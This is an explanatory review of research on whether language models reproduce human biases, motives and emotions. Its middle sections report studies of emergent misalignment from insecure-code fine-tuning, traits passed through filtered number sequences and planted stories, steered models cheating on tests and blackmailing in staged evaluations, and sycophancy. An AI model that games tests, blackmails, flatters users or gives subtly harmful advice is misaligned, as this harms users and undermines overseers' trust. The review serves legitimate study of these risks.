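# Whether language models reproduce human psychology, and what that does to the people who read them

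## What it means for a model to reproduce human psychology

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these programs. Developers train them on an enormous quantity of text, most of it written by people. People misjudge odds and scheme for promotion, and their writing often shows it. Psychologists, economists and computer scientists have studied whether the models reproduce human psychology, including its errors of judgement, its self-deceptions (false beliefs that a person keeps because of something they want) and its motives for power. They have also studied whether reading and talking to the models changes people's judgement and how they understand themselves.

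### How a language model is made

Developers train a model in two phases, the first of which is pretraining. The model receives the opening of a document, such as a news article or a forum thread, and predicts how it continues. An algorithm compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the connections inside the model to make the next prediction slightly better, repeating this over billions or trillions of examples. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives examples of how predicting well can take more than repeating text. Continuing a worked answer to "What is 347 × 28?" takes a method for long multiplication. In another example, a Claude model completed a story about a woman called Linda, who wants a job reference from her former colleague David and doesn't know that he wants the same job. David writes her a lukewarm one. It is hard to produce text like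 that without some internal representation of what David wants and what Linda doesn't know.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues documents. Given a question, it may answer, or it may add more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. Developers then use post-training to turn the base model into an assistant. They format text as a conversation between a user and an "Assistant", have the model write the Assistant's lines, and train it to make the responses they want more likely, partly by rewarding answers that human raters or other models prefer.

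No one writes an instruction telling a model to throw good money after bad or to enjoy being in charge. Engineers write the training procedure, and the model's habits come from the text and the rewards, so researchers have to test whether it has a given human bias. There are reasons to expect some human-like behavior. Developers cannot prescribe the Assistant's conduct for every situation, and Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, suggest that in the remaining situations a model draws on what pretraining taught it about people. (They work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, as do Marks, Lindsey and Olah.) Marks and colleagues report that assistants often appear to express frustration at a hard task "despite no explicit training to do so". They also describe a Claude model running a vending machine business that promised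 a customer it would deliver in person, wearing a navy blazer and red tie. They explain such behavior in terms of personas, which are characters with traits and aims that a model has learned to simulate from text.

### Bias, power motive, self-concept

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of judgement or choice from a stated standard. Random errors are not biases, and without a stated standard there is only a difference of opinion. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) uses the two standards most common in economics. The standard for choices is expected utility, which weights the value of each possible outcome by its probability, and the standard for beliefs is Bayes' law, the probability rule for revising an opinion when new evidence arrives.

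In 1979, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published a pair of questions that people tend to answer inconsistently. Suppose a person has just received $1,000 and may now take either another $500 for certain or a coin toss that pays another $1,000 or nothing. Most people take the certain $500. Now suppose the person has received $2,000 and must either give back $500 for certain or toss a coin to lose $1,000 or nothing. Most people toss the coin. In both cases, the certain option leaves the person with $1,500 and the coin toss leaves either $1,000 or $2,000, so anyone who prefers certainty in one case ought to prefer it in the other.

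The sunk-cost fallacy is a more everyday example. A man has paid £80 for a theatre ticket, but on the night he has a heavy cold and would rather stay in. He goes anyway because he has paid, even though the £80 is gone whatever he does and only the evening ahead should affect his decision.

A power motive is a lasting concern with having influence or control over others. Psychologists usually group it with the motives for achievement and affiliation. *Stability of and Changes in Implicit Motives*, a review of the research, defines it as a need to experience having an impact on others, and *Need for Affiliation as a Motivational Add-On for Leadership Behaviors* adds that people with this motive take pleasure in influencing what others do, feel and believe. For example, three people might volunteer to chair a residents' committee for different reasons. Ann wants the roof mended properly, Ben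 wants company, and Carla enjoys having people do as she suggests. Only Carla's reason is a power motive, even though all three volunteered for the same role. Similarly, a program that takes control of something to finish a task has done what a power-seeker might do, but the act alone doesn't reveal a lasting concern with control.

The question about readers involves self-concept, which is a person's beliefs about their own traits, abilities and character. *AI-exhibited Personality Traits Can Shape Human Self-concept through Conversations* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the answer to "Who am I?" These beliefs have consequences whether or not they are accurate. For example, someone who notices that company energises her may conclude that she is an extravert and then look for a job in sales.

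### Three senses of "reproduce"

If a language model is asked what the man with the theatre ticket should do and answers "go", as most people would, that is a behavioural match. If its answers also change with circumstances as people's do, favouring going more strongly when the ticket cost £150 and hardly at all when it was a gift, that is a functional match, which suggests a similar process. Whether the model feels anything about the waste is a question about felt experience. People often confuse these claims, for example by treating "the model shows loss aversion" as if it meant "the model hates losing".

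Cognitive science has had a version of this distinction for four decades. Zenon Pylyshyn called two systems weakly equivalent when they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and strongly equivalent when they also use the same steps on the same basic machinery. Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026) argue in *Process-Constituted Intelligence* that the strong standard is too strict for any comparison between a brain and a computer, and they require only shared features of the process, such as trial and revision. Functional match is a looser standard of this kind.

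They also describe a model, Centaur, that has the weak kind without the strong. Its makers further trained a language model on more than ten million human choices from 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicts people's behaviour in new tasks better than models designed for those tasks. But while a person would need the task instructions to know what to do, Centaur often still fits people's choices after experimenters remove the instructions or replace them with misleading ones.

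The clearest attempt to pull behavioural and functional match apart uses jam. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, start from a theory of how people choose between a standard jar and a fancy one. Each jar has a price *p* and a quality *q*, and its value to the shopper is

value = (weight on quality × *q*) − (weight on price × *p*).

Context changes how much weight a person gives to quality and price. In an organic farm shop, people think of jam as a treat, so quality counts for more and price for less than in a convenience store. If that is right, people in the farm shop should buy more fancy jam, and they should respond less to changes in price and more to changes in quality. A fixed bonus for whatever looks luxurious would also increase sales of fancy jam, but it would not change how people respond to price and quality, so sales alone cannot show how the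 choice was made.

Sun and colleagues gave 12 models about 140,000 choices between products, with cues that suggested either a treat or a routine purchase, and varied the prices and qualities. Every model's choices shifted as people's do, and the average model was more than twice as likely to pick the premium product after a treat cue. The researchers could measure responsiveness to price and quality in ten of the models. Only 26% of the combinations of model and cue showed both of the predicted changes in responsiveness, while 62% showed one and 12% showed neither.

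That is good evidence against a full functional match, with two reservations. First, no group of people answered the same questions. The human side of the comparison comes from a theory and earlier studies, so the conclusion depends on how good the theory is. Second, the results matched other parts of the theory. The cues had the most effect on products that are neither obviously a treat nor obviously a staple, as one would expect if the models, like people, first sort a purchase into a category.

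A model can give the same answers as people without reaching them the way people do. It may copy what it is told about human preferences. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, told ChatGPT-4o and Qwen, a Chinese model, about two invented currencies of equal value, and added that people prefer 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. People would prefer the larger amount whichever currency it was in, so this is no evidence that they like Tenits more, but the models still favoured Tenits. A model may also recognise the test. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, restaged Solomon Asch's experiment, in which people go along with a group's plainly wrong answer about the length of a line. OpenAI's downloadable model gpt-oss-120B never conformed when the task was unlabelled, but it conformed in 83% of the critical trials when the prompt named the Asch experiment. Two smaller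 models barely reacted to the name, so the effect is not general, but it is a reason to be cautious about testing models with any experiment that appears in textbooks.

It is easiest to confuse a functional match with felt experience when the subject is emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for patterns of activity inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to emotion words. When a user mentions having taken Tylenol, a painkiller, the "afraid" pattern grows stronger as the stated dose rises towards dangerous levels, even though little else in the message changes. Artificially strengthening the "blissful" pattern while the model read about an activity raised its preference for that activity, and strengthening the "hostile" pattern lowered it. The researchers call this "functional emotions" and state explicitly that it does not imply any subjective experience.

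The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, think that even "functional" is too generous. Leaving feeling aside, they argue that fear in a person narrows attention, speeds up decisions and lasts for a while, whereas Claude's patterns only influence the next words, as any other piece of context would. The Anthropic findings partly support them on duration, since the patterns follow whatever emotion is relevant at that point in the text and do not by themselves keep a lasting record of anyone's mood. The disagreement is largely about which functions of an emotion must be present before the word applies, and more data on Claude won't resolve that alone, so anyone claiming a functional match needs to specify which function they mean.

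Experiments on a model's answers, and on the internal patterns behind them, give evidence about whether it matches humans in behaviour and function, but they do not settle whether it feels anything. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) argues that researchers can study how a system's internal states cause its behaviour without knowing whether it is conscious.

### Effect sizes and human comparison groups

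Cohen's d measures effect size as the difference between two group averages divided by the spread within the groups. A d of 0.5 means that the averages differ by half the typical spread. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. A human comparison group matters because a model can depart from the rational standard in ways that people don't, and we can only tell whether it has by comparing its answers with people's answers to the same question.

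A d calculated from a model's answers needs careful interpretation, because the "group" is usually one program run many times. In a companion study with the same two currencies, Yechiam and Tarabeih told the models that people would rather have 11 Tenits than 12 Tanas, a real preference this time. The effect on the models' own choices had a d of 0.61, which would be respectable in a study of people. But Bose notes that repeated runs of one model are far more alike than a sample of people, and less spread means a bigger d for the same gap. A two-point difference gives a d of 0.5 if the standard deviation is four points, and a d of 2 if it is one point.

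Bini and colleagues sort every answer into rational, human-like or neither, but a study without a human comparison group can't identify the third category. Bose's test of anchoring, the pull of a previously mentioned number on a later estimate, shows what can go wrong. On a scale where 0 is no pull and 1 is repeating the number, people score about 0.49. gpt-oss-120B scored exactly 0 on general knowledge and around 0.95 on invented quantities, about which it could know nothing. The average is about 0.48, almost the human figure, even though the model's typical answer didn't resemble a person's in either condition.

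Whether a language model shows a sunk-cost effect depends on the model and on what the experimenter records. Bose found essentially no effect in gpt-oss-120B, compared with about 35 percentage points for people in older studies. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026), a model called Jev refused to invest in every one of its 2,000 responses, so its choices showed no effect either. But earlier spending raised the probability that Jev assigned to investing from 1% to between 6% and 7% in the original version of the task. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) measured how long models stick with a goal that they would do better to drop. Gemini 2.5 Pro and one Qwen model persisted about as much as people, while GPT-5 persisted more than people did, a difference that would have been missed without human data for comparison.

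### Why the two questions are separate

A model may not need to resemble people in order to influence them. According to earlier research on conversation between people, which Li and colleagues review, a person's self-concept shifts in response to the personality they perceive in a partner's wording and style, regardless of the partner's actual personality. A chatbot supplies plenty of both wording and style. It might also alter someone's self-concept through sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user more than the facts warrant, and do so more steadily than any friend would.

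A model could change people's idea of the human mind even if it doesn't think like a human, because people may mistakenly believe that it does. *LLMorphism* (2026) defines LLMorphism as the biased belief that human thinking works like a language model. The paper suggests that readers notice that a model's sentences resemble ours, infer that the thinking behind them is also similar, and then conclude that their own minds work like the model.

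Conversely, a model might reproduce the sunk-cost fallacy exactly without changing its users, because they already reason that way or because they only ask it for recipes. Li and colleagues acknowledge that people who see a chatbot as just a tool may be less open to its influence.

One link between the questions is that a human bias reproduced by a model could pass to the people who read its output. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, observe that models tend to repeat the most frequent patterns of word use in their training text, and that model output is becoming a common way to pass on knowledge. Only an experiment on readers can show whether they pick up the bias.

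## Why learning from human text could carry human psychology into a model

The persona selection model, which Marks and colleagues published in February 2026, is the most developed theory of why a program that learns to predict text would behave like a person. They credit the main idea to earlier work by Andreas (2022), Hubinger et al. (2023), Shanahan et al. (2023), Byrnes (2024), and the pseudonymous writers janus (2022) and nostalgebraist (2025).

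### From many characters to one

As the story of Linda and David illustrated, predicting text well requires some representation of what the people in it want and know. Marks and colleagues suggest that, after enough practice, the model is like a novelist with a huge cast of characters. Some resemble real people, and others come from fiction, including machines such as HAL 9000.

The Assistant is one of these characters. Even a base model works as a crude chatbot if someone lays out its input as a conversation between a user and a helpful Assistant, because it will write the Assistant's next line as it would write anyone's. At that stage, the Assistant could still turn out to be kind, rude or manipulative. Post-training narrows this down. Marks and colleagues treat each training example as evidence about who the Assistant is, in line with Bayes' law:

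new weight on a character ∝ old weight × probability that this character would respond that way

On one view, developers refine a character that the model could already write, and the character keeps traits that nobody chose. When a user asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". OpenAI's model o3 has sometimes reported that it ran code on its own MacBook Pro, though it has no laptop. Traits can also come from fictional machines. When researchers wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, using a phrase about not revealing its secret goal, the model continued with "making paperclips". That is a stock example of a runaway machine's goal, and Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training would have encouraged that answer.

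Under the theory, the Assistant's character can shift with the conversation and learn skills that no character in the training text had, and the model sometimes drops the character and simply continues a document. The theory is about the character rather than the program that writes it. Marks and colleagues think it reasonable to discuss the Assistant's goals and beliefs, much as people discuss Hamlet's, but they are warier of attributing goals or beliefs to the program.

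### Narrow training that spreads

If training examples are evidence about a character, then teaching a model a few bad habits should change much more than those habits. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) found an extreme case in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model a little further, on a specialised set of 6,000 examples. In each example, a user asked for help with code and the Assistant supplied code with a security hole, without mentioning it. The researchers then asked the model eight open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

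Before this training, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers, meaning answers that were harmful or hostile in ways its developers did not intend. Afterwards, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, and the figure for the newer GPT-4.1 was about 50%. Some answers said that AI should enslave humans, and others praised Nazi ideology. Betley and colleagues call the effect emergent misalignment.

The persona selection model explains this by what such code implies about the person who wrote it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model starts with odds of 99 to 1 that the Assistant is a careful programmer rather than a saboteur. The careful programmer leaves a security hole in one answer out of 100, and the saboteur in one out of two. After one insecure answer, the odds fall to about 2 to 1. After a second, the saboteur is about 25 times as likely as the careful programmer. A saboteur probably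 has unpleasant views on other subjects too.

The same arithmetic explains why reframing the request helps. In one of Betley and colleagues' control experiments, the user asked for insecure code, for teaching, for example. The model was trained on the same code as before but did not become broadly misaligned. A careful programmer and a saboteur would both have done as the user asked, so the code barely changes the odds between them. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between a child learning to bully and learning to play a bully in the school play.

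Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) turned this into a method in *Inoculation Prompting*, with a somewhat different explanation. They put the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every training example and removed it before testing. The models still learned the narrow habit but showed far less general malice. Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the bad examples less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change overall.

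This explanation doesn't require the model to infer a character. In another of their experiments, the training answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. With "You always speak in Spanish" before each training example, the model later answered in English, often still in capitals. Neither trait suggests a villain. The explanation is compatible with the persona account, because an answer that any character would have given is also unsurprising. But only the persona account explains why training on insecure code should lead to talk of enslaving humans in particular.

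Some results fit the persona account less well. Tan and colleagues also trained a model to express odd tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, and it became somewhat misaligned, while a model trained to express popular tastes did not. Perhaps the training led the model to adopt a contrarian persona. But if researchers can find a fitting persona for any result after seeing it, the result doesn't test the account.

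The experiment in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (*Nature*, 2026) is harder to explain this way. Researchers had a misaligned version of GPT-4.1 write sequences of numbers, then deleted any sequence containing one of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Training a model on the remaining sequences could still make it misaligned. Those sequences have no obvious link to any sort of person, so some traits may pass between models by a route that has little to do with character.

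Another, simpler explanation of emergent misalignment is that fine-tuning damages earlier safety training. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues that narrow fine-tuning erodes the internal structures behind a model's good behaviour. A base model has had no safety training to erode, so Betley and colleagues tested this explanation by fine-tuning one from the Qwen family on the insecure code. The model answered every question with more code, so they had to place their questions inside a programming task. It then gave misaligned answers at a high rate, while a base model trained on secure code did not. The exact rate is uncertain because an answer such as a pop-up reading "join my cult" could be counted as either bad code or a sign of misalignment. Still, the erosion of safety training can explain at most part of emergent misalignment.

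### Traits from characters in stories

Those experiments trained the Assistant on its own bad behaviour, but in *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories whose characters were all human. In 100 of the stories, someone asks for advice and then insults the helper, who stays friendly but begins to give subtly harmful advice. The researchers then tested the model in ordinary chats on topics the stories had not covered. The Assistant never gave harmful advice when the user stayed polite, but it did so in 16% of conversations when the user turned rude, compared with 0.9% for a model fine-tuned only on harmless stories.

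In a second experiment, researchers trained Kimi-K2.6 on stories in which a helper gives good spreadsheet advice but the narration hints at reluctance, with fingers that pause mid-keystroke. Given a choice between a spreadsheet task and comforting someone, the trained model chose the spreadsheet 16% of the time. It chose the spreadsheet 43% of the time after neutral stories and 66% after stories in which the helper's body language suggested pleasure.

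The Assistant picked up quirks more often from characters who resembled it. The researchers mixed stories about helpful people, who started talking about bees when someone told them not to do something, with stories about dismissive people, who talked about crows instead. They also swapped the animals, in case bees were easier to learn. In tests, the Assistant showed the helpful characters' quirk about 50% of the time and the dismissive characters' quirk about 10% of the time. When an instruction told the model to be dismissive, the dismissive characters' quirk became the more common one.

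Similarity in background mattered as well as similarity in manners. In stories that were identical except for a mug or sweatshirt linking the helper to a university, the Assistant showed the quirks of helpers from places like Harvard and MIT in 49.6% of tests, and those of helpers from less selective universities in 21.7%. If biases of judgement spread in the same way, an assistant's mistakes should resemble those of educated advisers more than those of the general public, but these experiments did not test that.

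The results support the idea that human characters shape the Assistant, but they complicate the persona selection model. A story about Mai and Marco is not direct evidence about who the Assistant is, and the training text probably didn't contain a type of person who brings up bees when told "don't". The researchers suggest that the model matches internal states, so it behaves the same way after an insult in a chat as after an insult in a story if its states at those two points are similar enough. It is unclear how much this matters in ordinary training, because the stories were artificial and concentrated, and in a base model the effect was much weaker when the researchers mixed them with text of the kind used in pretraining.

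### What the Assistant shares with other characters inside the model

If the Assistant is one character among many, the model should write it using the same internal mechanisms it uses for the others. Marks and colleagues collect several cases of this. One pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet appears both when the Assistant faces an ethical dilemma and when a character in a story does. A pattern in GPT-4o that controls emergent misalignment also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary documents.

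Sofroniew and colleagues made the most detailed study, using Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless", the model wrote one-paragraph stories that conveyed the emotion without naming it. It wrote 12 stories on each of 100 topics for every word, about 205,000 in all. The researchers recorded the model's internal activity on these stories, averaged it for each emotion, and subtracted the average across all emotions. This gave them an "emotion vector" for each emotion, which is a direction in the space of the model's possible activity. Researchers can measure how strongly a text activates a vector, or add it to the model's activity, which they call steering.

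The emotion vectors differ from one another in much the same ways as people judge emotions to differ. The main dimension along which they vary correlates at 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant each emotion is, and the second at 0.66 with ratings of how intense it is. (A correlation of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.) Sofroniew and colleagues don't emphasize this result, because an analysis of the words alone might show something similar.

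The vectors' effect on behaviour is better evidence. The researchers gave Claude a list of 64 activities, asked it to choose between them two at a time, and turned its choices into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Steering with the "blissful" vector raised an activity's score by an average of 212 points, and steering with the "hostile" vector lowered it by an average of 303.

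They also gave the model programming tasks that it could pass only by cheating. It cheated about 5% of the time when they strongly suppressed the "desperate" vector and about 70% of the time when they strongly boosted it. Boosting it also raised the rate of blackmail in a staged test. In one example with a moderate boost, the model cheated but showed no sign of desperation in its writing. Because steering is artificial, these results show that the patterns can change behaviour but provide less evidence of how often they do so in normal use.

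Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether these emotion patterns were specific to the Assistant by using conversations in which the two speakers had different emotions. The model had one set of patterns for whoever was speaking and another for the other party. It made almost no difference whether the speaker was the user, the Assistant or "Person 1". This is what one would expect if the Assistant draws on general machinery for writing characters. It also differs from human psychology, because people feel only their own emotions at first hand.

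The researchers acknowledge that they could have missed patterns specific to the Assistant. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reports that the Assistant is structurally distinct from other characters in a model's internal activity. It also cites earlier findings that some post-trained models can recognise their own text, while base models cannot. The Assistant may therefore share its emotional vocabulary with other characters but differ from them in other ways.

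### Three rival accounts

The spreadsheet experiment is evidence against the view that a model only matches surface patterns. If that view were right, what a model learns would follow the wording of its training examples and disappear when the wording changes, but the model came to avoid spreadsheets even though no character ever said that they disliked them. Wording and format still matter. Betley and colleagues found that misalignment was stronger when their questions looked like the training examples, and some models that had seemed unaffected became misaligned when they had to answer in the form of code.

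Some mistakes also look very unlike a person's. When a user asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, it worked out privately that this was right, but answered that it was incorrect, then apologised and said that it was true. Marks and colleagues attribute such cases to the model writing its character poorly. A novelist who thinks that water boils at 50°C will create characters who think so too, and they are still characters. This reply is reasonable, but it could explain away almost any odd behaviour, and they concede that it is often hard to tell whether a given behaviour supports their theory. Skilful, consistent behaviour unlike that of any character in the training text would be better evidence against it.

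The second account holds that the model is an alien agent that plays the Assistant for its own purposes. It is often pictured as a shoggoth, a tentacled monster, wearing a friendly mask. Such an agent should have goals that belong to no character and that persist when it stops playing the Assistant. One way to look for these goals is to prompt the model without the chat format. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats this way, it produced what looked like part of a data file, as a base model might. Marks and colleagues say that post-trained models usually show no more sign of goals outside chats than base models do.

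Researchers wrote a message in which a user offers Claude Sonnet 4.5 one of two tasks, depending on a coin toss. Heads means a probability problem about dice, which the model prefers, and tails means a program for poisoning a city's water. The message stops just before the result. The model continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, although it was writing the user's words rather than the Assistant's. Across 50 versions of the test, the base model gave heads and tails close to even odds.

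The program itself may have preferences, or the Assistant's preferences may leak into everything it writes, and the experiment can't show which. There are also possibilities in between. For example, a simple mechanism that switched to a new character whenever the user seemed bored would pursue the user's attention, even if none of the characters wanted it. The alien account is hard to refute from behaviour alone, because a perfect actor would never break character. It would lose much of its support if researchers found that a model's goal-directed behaviour came only from the machinery the model uses for characters in stories.

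The third account is that post-training makes models human-like, because raters reward answers that sound human. Marks and colleagues think this is partly true, since Anthropic trains Claude to respond warmly. If it were the main cause, base models should lack human-like traits, and assistants should mostly show traits that raters enjoy. But Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, which raters are unlikely to reward, and its reasoning seemed to get worse when it did.

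Evidence from base models, which have not yet had post-training, suggests that patterns for personas and emotions form during pretraining. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) followed the open model OLMo-3 7B across 17 pretraining snapshots. Patterns for personas, such as an evil one, appeared early and remained stable. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that researchers can read emotion from the internal activity of base models as accurately as from that of assistants, and that post-training rearranges this information without creating it.

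Sofroniew and colleagues compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 before and after post-training. The activity of the emotion vectors in the two versions correlated at 0.83 on neutral questions and 0.67 on emotionally difficult ones. Post-training moved the model towards "brooding" and "gloomy" and away from "playful" and "enthusiastic", and it is not obvious that raters would prefer this change. The model's preferences among activities stayed much the same, except that its preference for harmful tasks fell.

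These base models may not be a clean test. When the researchers asked the base Claude model how it felt about possibly being retired, it described itself as an AI assistant created by Anthropic. This suggests that its pretraining text already included material about such assistants, perhaps including conversations with earlier ones that human raters had helped to shape. A base model trained on no text about modern chatbots would be a better test. For now, the evidence suggests that pretraining gives models most of their human-like behaviour and post-training changes how much of it appears. Biases of judgement need a separate comparison of base models with assistants.

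### How complete the theory is, and how long it may last

Marks and colleagues are confident that personas explain an important part of how current assistants behave. They are less sure that personas explain all of it, since post-training might also give a model goals of its own. Post-training does add some new internal features, though in one study they cite, fewer than 1% of the features examined were specific to the post-trained model. Such features often relate to behaviour like refusing requests, and it is unclear whether they extend the Assistant's character or belong to something else.

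Marks and colleagues are also unsure whether the theory will continue to hold. Programs have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level by trial and reward alone, without learning from human games, so skilful pursuit of a goal doesn't require a human character. As more of a model's training takes this form, the people in its pretraining text may have less influence on its behaviour. Developers increased post-training considerably during 2025, and Marks and colleagues had not noticed the theory becoming less useful, but this is only an impression.

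They think the theory is more likely to fail if developers train models for work that no human character does, such as running machinery in hundreds of factories at once. But conversations with each generation of assistants, and commentary about them, become training text for the next generation, so later models may draw on earlier chatbots as well as on people.

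## Experiments on human biases in models' judgements and choices

Psychologists have spent half a century collecting questions that people reliably get wrong, and in the early 2020s researchers began putting them to language models. In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, Binz and Schulz (2022) tried one of the best known on GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Respondents read that a woman called Linda is outspoken, bright and politically active, and say whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The second answer can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Most people choose it anyway, a mistake psychologists call the conjunction fallacy, and GPT-3 chose it too.

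GPT-3 also made a common human error about sample size. A small hospital will have more days than a large one on which over 60% of newborns are boys, because small samples vary more, but people tend to expect no difference. GPT-3 did better than people on a puzzle about a taxi accident, where people often ignore how common each colour of taxi is in the city. The resemblance to people was therefore partial from the start, and it has changed with newer models. A year later, in *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?* (2023), ChatGPT committed the conjunction fallacy in 18 of 20 trials, compared with 10 of 20 people.

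### Two gambles that come to the same thing

Kahneman and Tversky's pair of gambles shows what it takes to break the economists' standard for choices. The first question offers a certain $500 or an even chance of $1,000 on top of $1,000 already received. The second takes away a certain $500, or $1,000 with an even chance, from $2,000 already received. Expected utility theory looks only at the wealth a person ends up with. If W is what they owned beforehand and u is the value they place on a level of wealth, the options are:

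- certain option, first question: u(W + 1,000 + 500) = u(W + 1,500)
- certain option, second question: u(W + 2,000 − 500) = u(W + 1,500)
- gamble, first question: ½u(W + 2,000) + ½u(W + 1,000)
- gamble, second question: ½u(W + 1,000) + ½u(W + 2,000)

Each option in the first question is equivalent to one in the second, so someone who prefers either the certain option or the gamble in the first has no reason to switch in the second. But in the 1979 experiment, 84% of one group took the certain gain, while 69% of another group gambled rather than accept the certain loss.

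Kahneman and Tversky explain this with prospect theory, in which people value gains and losses rather than final wealth, and each further dollar gained or lost matters less than the one before. Suppose the value of a change is the square root of its size. A certain $500 is then worth 22.4 and an even chance of $1,000 is worth 15.8, so a person would choose the certain gain. If the amounts are losses instead, the options are worth −22.4 and −15.8, so the person would choose the gamble.

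Bini and colleagues gave each of 12 models both questions in a single prompt, with an instruction to treat them separately, and repeated this 100 times. They classed answers as rational if the model took the certain option both times, and as human-like if it switched the way people usually do. They classed gambling both times as "other", although that is also consistent with expected utility theory, so a model had to be cautious as well as consistent to count as rational.

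The pair was one of six questions about preferences. Ten more questions were about beliefs, such as how far to trust a small sample. For each of the four leading models, the table shows how many questions got mostly the kind of answer named.

| Model | Human-like on preferences (of 6) | Rational on beliefs (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 10 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 8 |
| GPT-4 | 3 | 8 |
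| Llama 3 70B | 3 | 5 |

Larger and newer models gave more human-like answers to preference questions and more rational answers to belief questions. Claude 3 Opus gave human-like answers to four of the six preference questions, the smaller Claude 3 Haiku to three and the older Claude 2 to one. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten belief questions correctly, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash five and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro two.

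A forecasting task gave a similar result for beliefs. Each model saw a chart of a number that followed the rule

xₜ = μ + ρxₜ₋₁ + εₜ

where μ is a constant, ρ is the share of the last value that carries over and ε is random noise. People tend to see more persistence in such a series than there is, as if ρ were higher. The smaller models made the same mistake. The larger ones came close to the true ρ when they forecast one step ahead, but overestimated it when they forecast five steps ahead.

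Bini and colleagues guess that training on human ratings makes models' preferences more human-like, and that more data and computing power make their beliefs more accurate. They did not test either idea.

### Newer models

Those 12 models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones look different, particularly on preferences. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested seven models from four developers, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on 30 short management scenarios. Each scenario has a plain version and a version with an irrelevant feature, such as a stray number. The bias score is

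s = k × (average answer with the feature − average answer without it) ÷ (number of options − 1)

where k is +1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means a shift in the human direction. If a stray number moves the average answer from option 5 to option 6 on an 11-point scale, s is 0.1.

Anchoring was the only one of six biases that went in the same direction as in people. It appeared in all seven models, with an average score of 0.16. Framing, the effect of describing the same outcomes as gains or as losses, scored −0.34, meaning that the wording shifted the models' answers in the opposite direction from people's. Loss aversion scored even lower, at −0.59, but results varied so much across its five scenarios that the average could be due to chance. Because the study had only five scenarios for each bias and no human group, it is better evidence that the old pattern no longer holds than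 of what has replaced it.

A model with a reversed framing effect is no more rational than a person with the usual one, since its answer still depends on wording that shouldn't matter. Kraishan suggests that training on human preferences may have overcorrected the usual effect. But Bini and colleagues cited the same kind of training to explain why models were becoming more human-like. This explanation needs to be tested directly, because it has been offered for opposite results.

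The newest models tested do very well on beliefs. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) gave mostly new questions to several models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Some concerned a test that detects 90% of people with a condition and gives a false alarm for 10% of people without it. If 1% of people have the condition, then 10 in every 1,000 have it and 9 of them test positive, along with 99 of the other 990. A positive result is therefore right 9 times in 108, or about 8% of the time. People often neglect the 1% and give a much higher figure. The models' errors were so small in the pilot that Jhang stopped treating these questions as a test of bias.

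Jhang also wrote 20 new character sketches in the style of Linda. One describes Tomasz, who spends his weekends in the hills with a camera and a field guide to birds. Is he more likely to drive a long-haul truck, or to drive one and belong to a birdwatching club? When Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the higher-effort version of Gemini 3.8 Flash estimated the two probabilities in separate conversations, they correctly rated the combination lower on average.

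Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) found that the probability judgements of GPT-5, an earlier model, were more coherent than people's. According to Jhang, GPT-5 broke the rules of probability in 18.8% of its judgements, while people did so in 58.5% of theirs.

Older models made more of these errors, and the errors somewhat resembled people's. Zhu and Griffiths (2024) asked models to judge the probability of the same events repeatedly. As with people, the answers varied most for events of medium probability and least for those near 0 or 100%. This would happen if both models and people estimated probabilities from a few remembered or imagined examples, because small samples vary most when the odds are even. However, answers on any scale with two ends have less room to vary near those ends, so this is weak evidence of a shared process.

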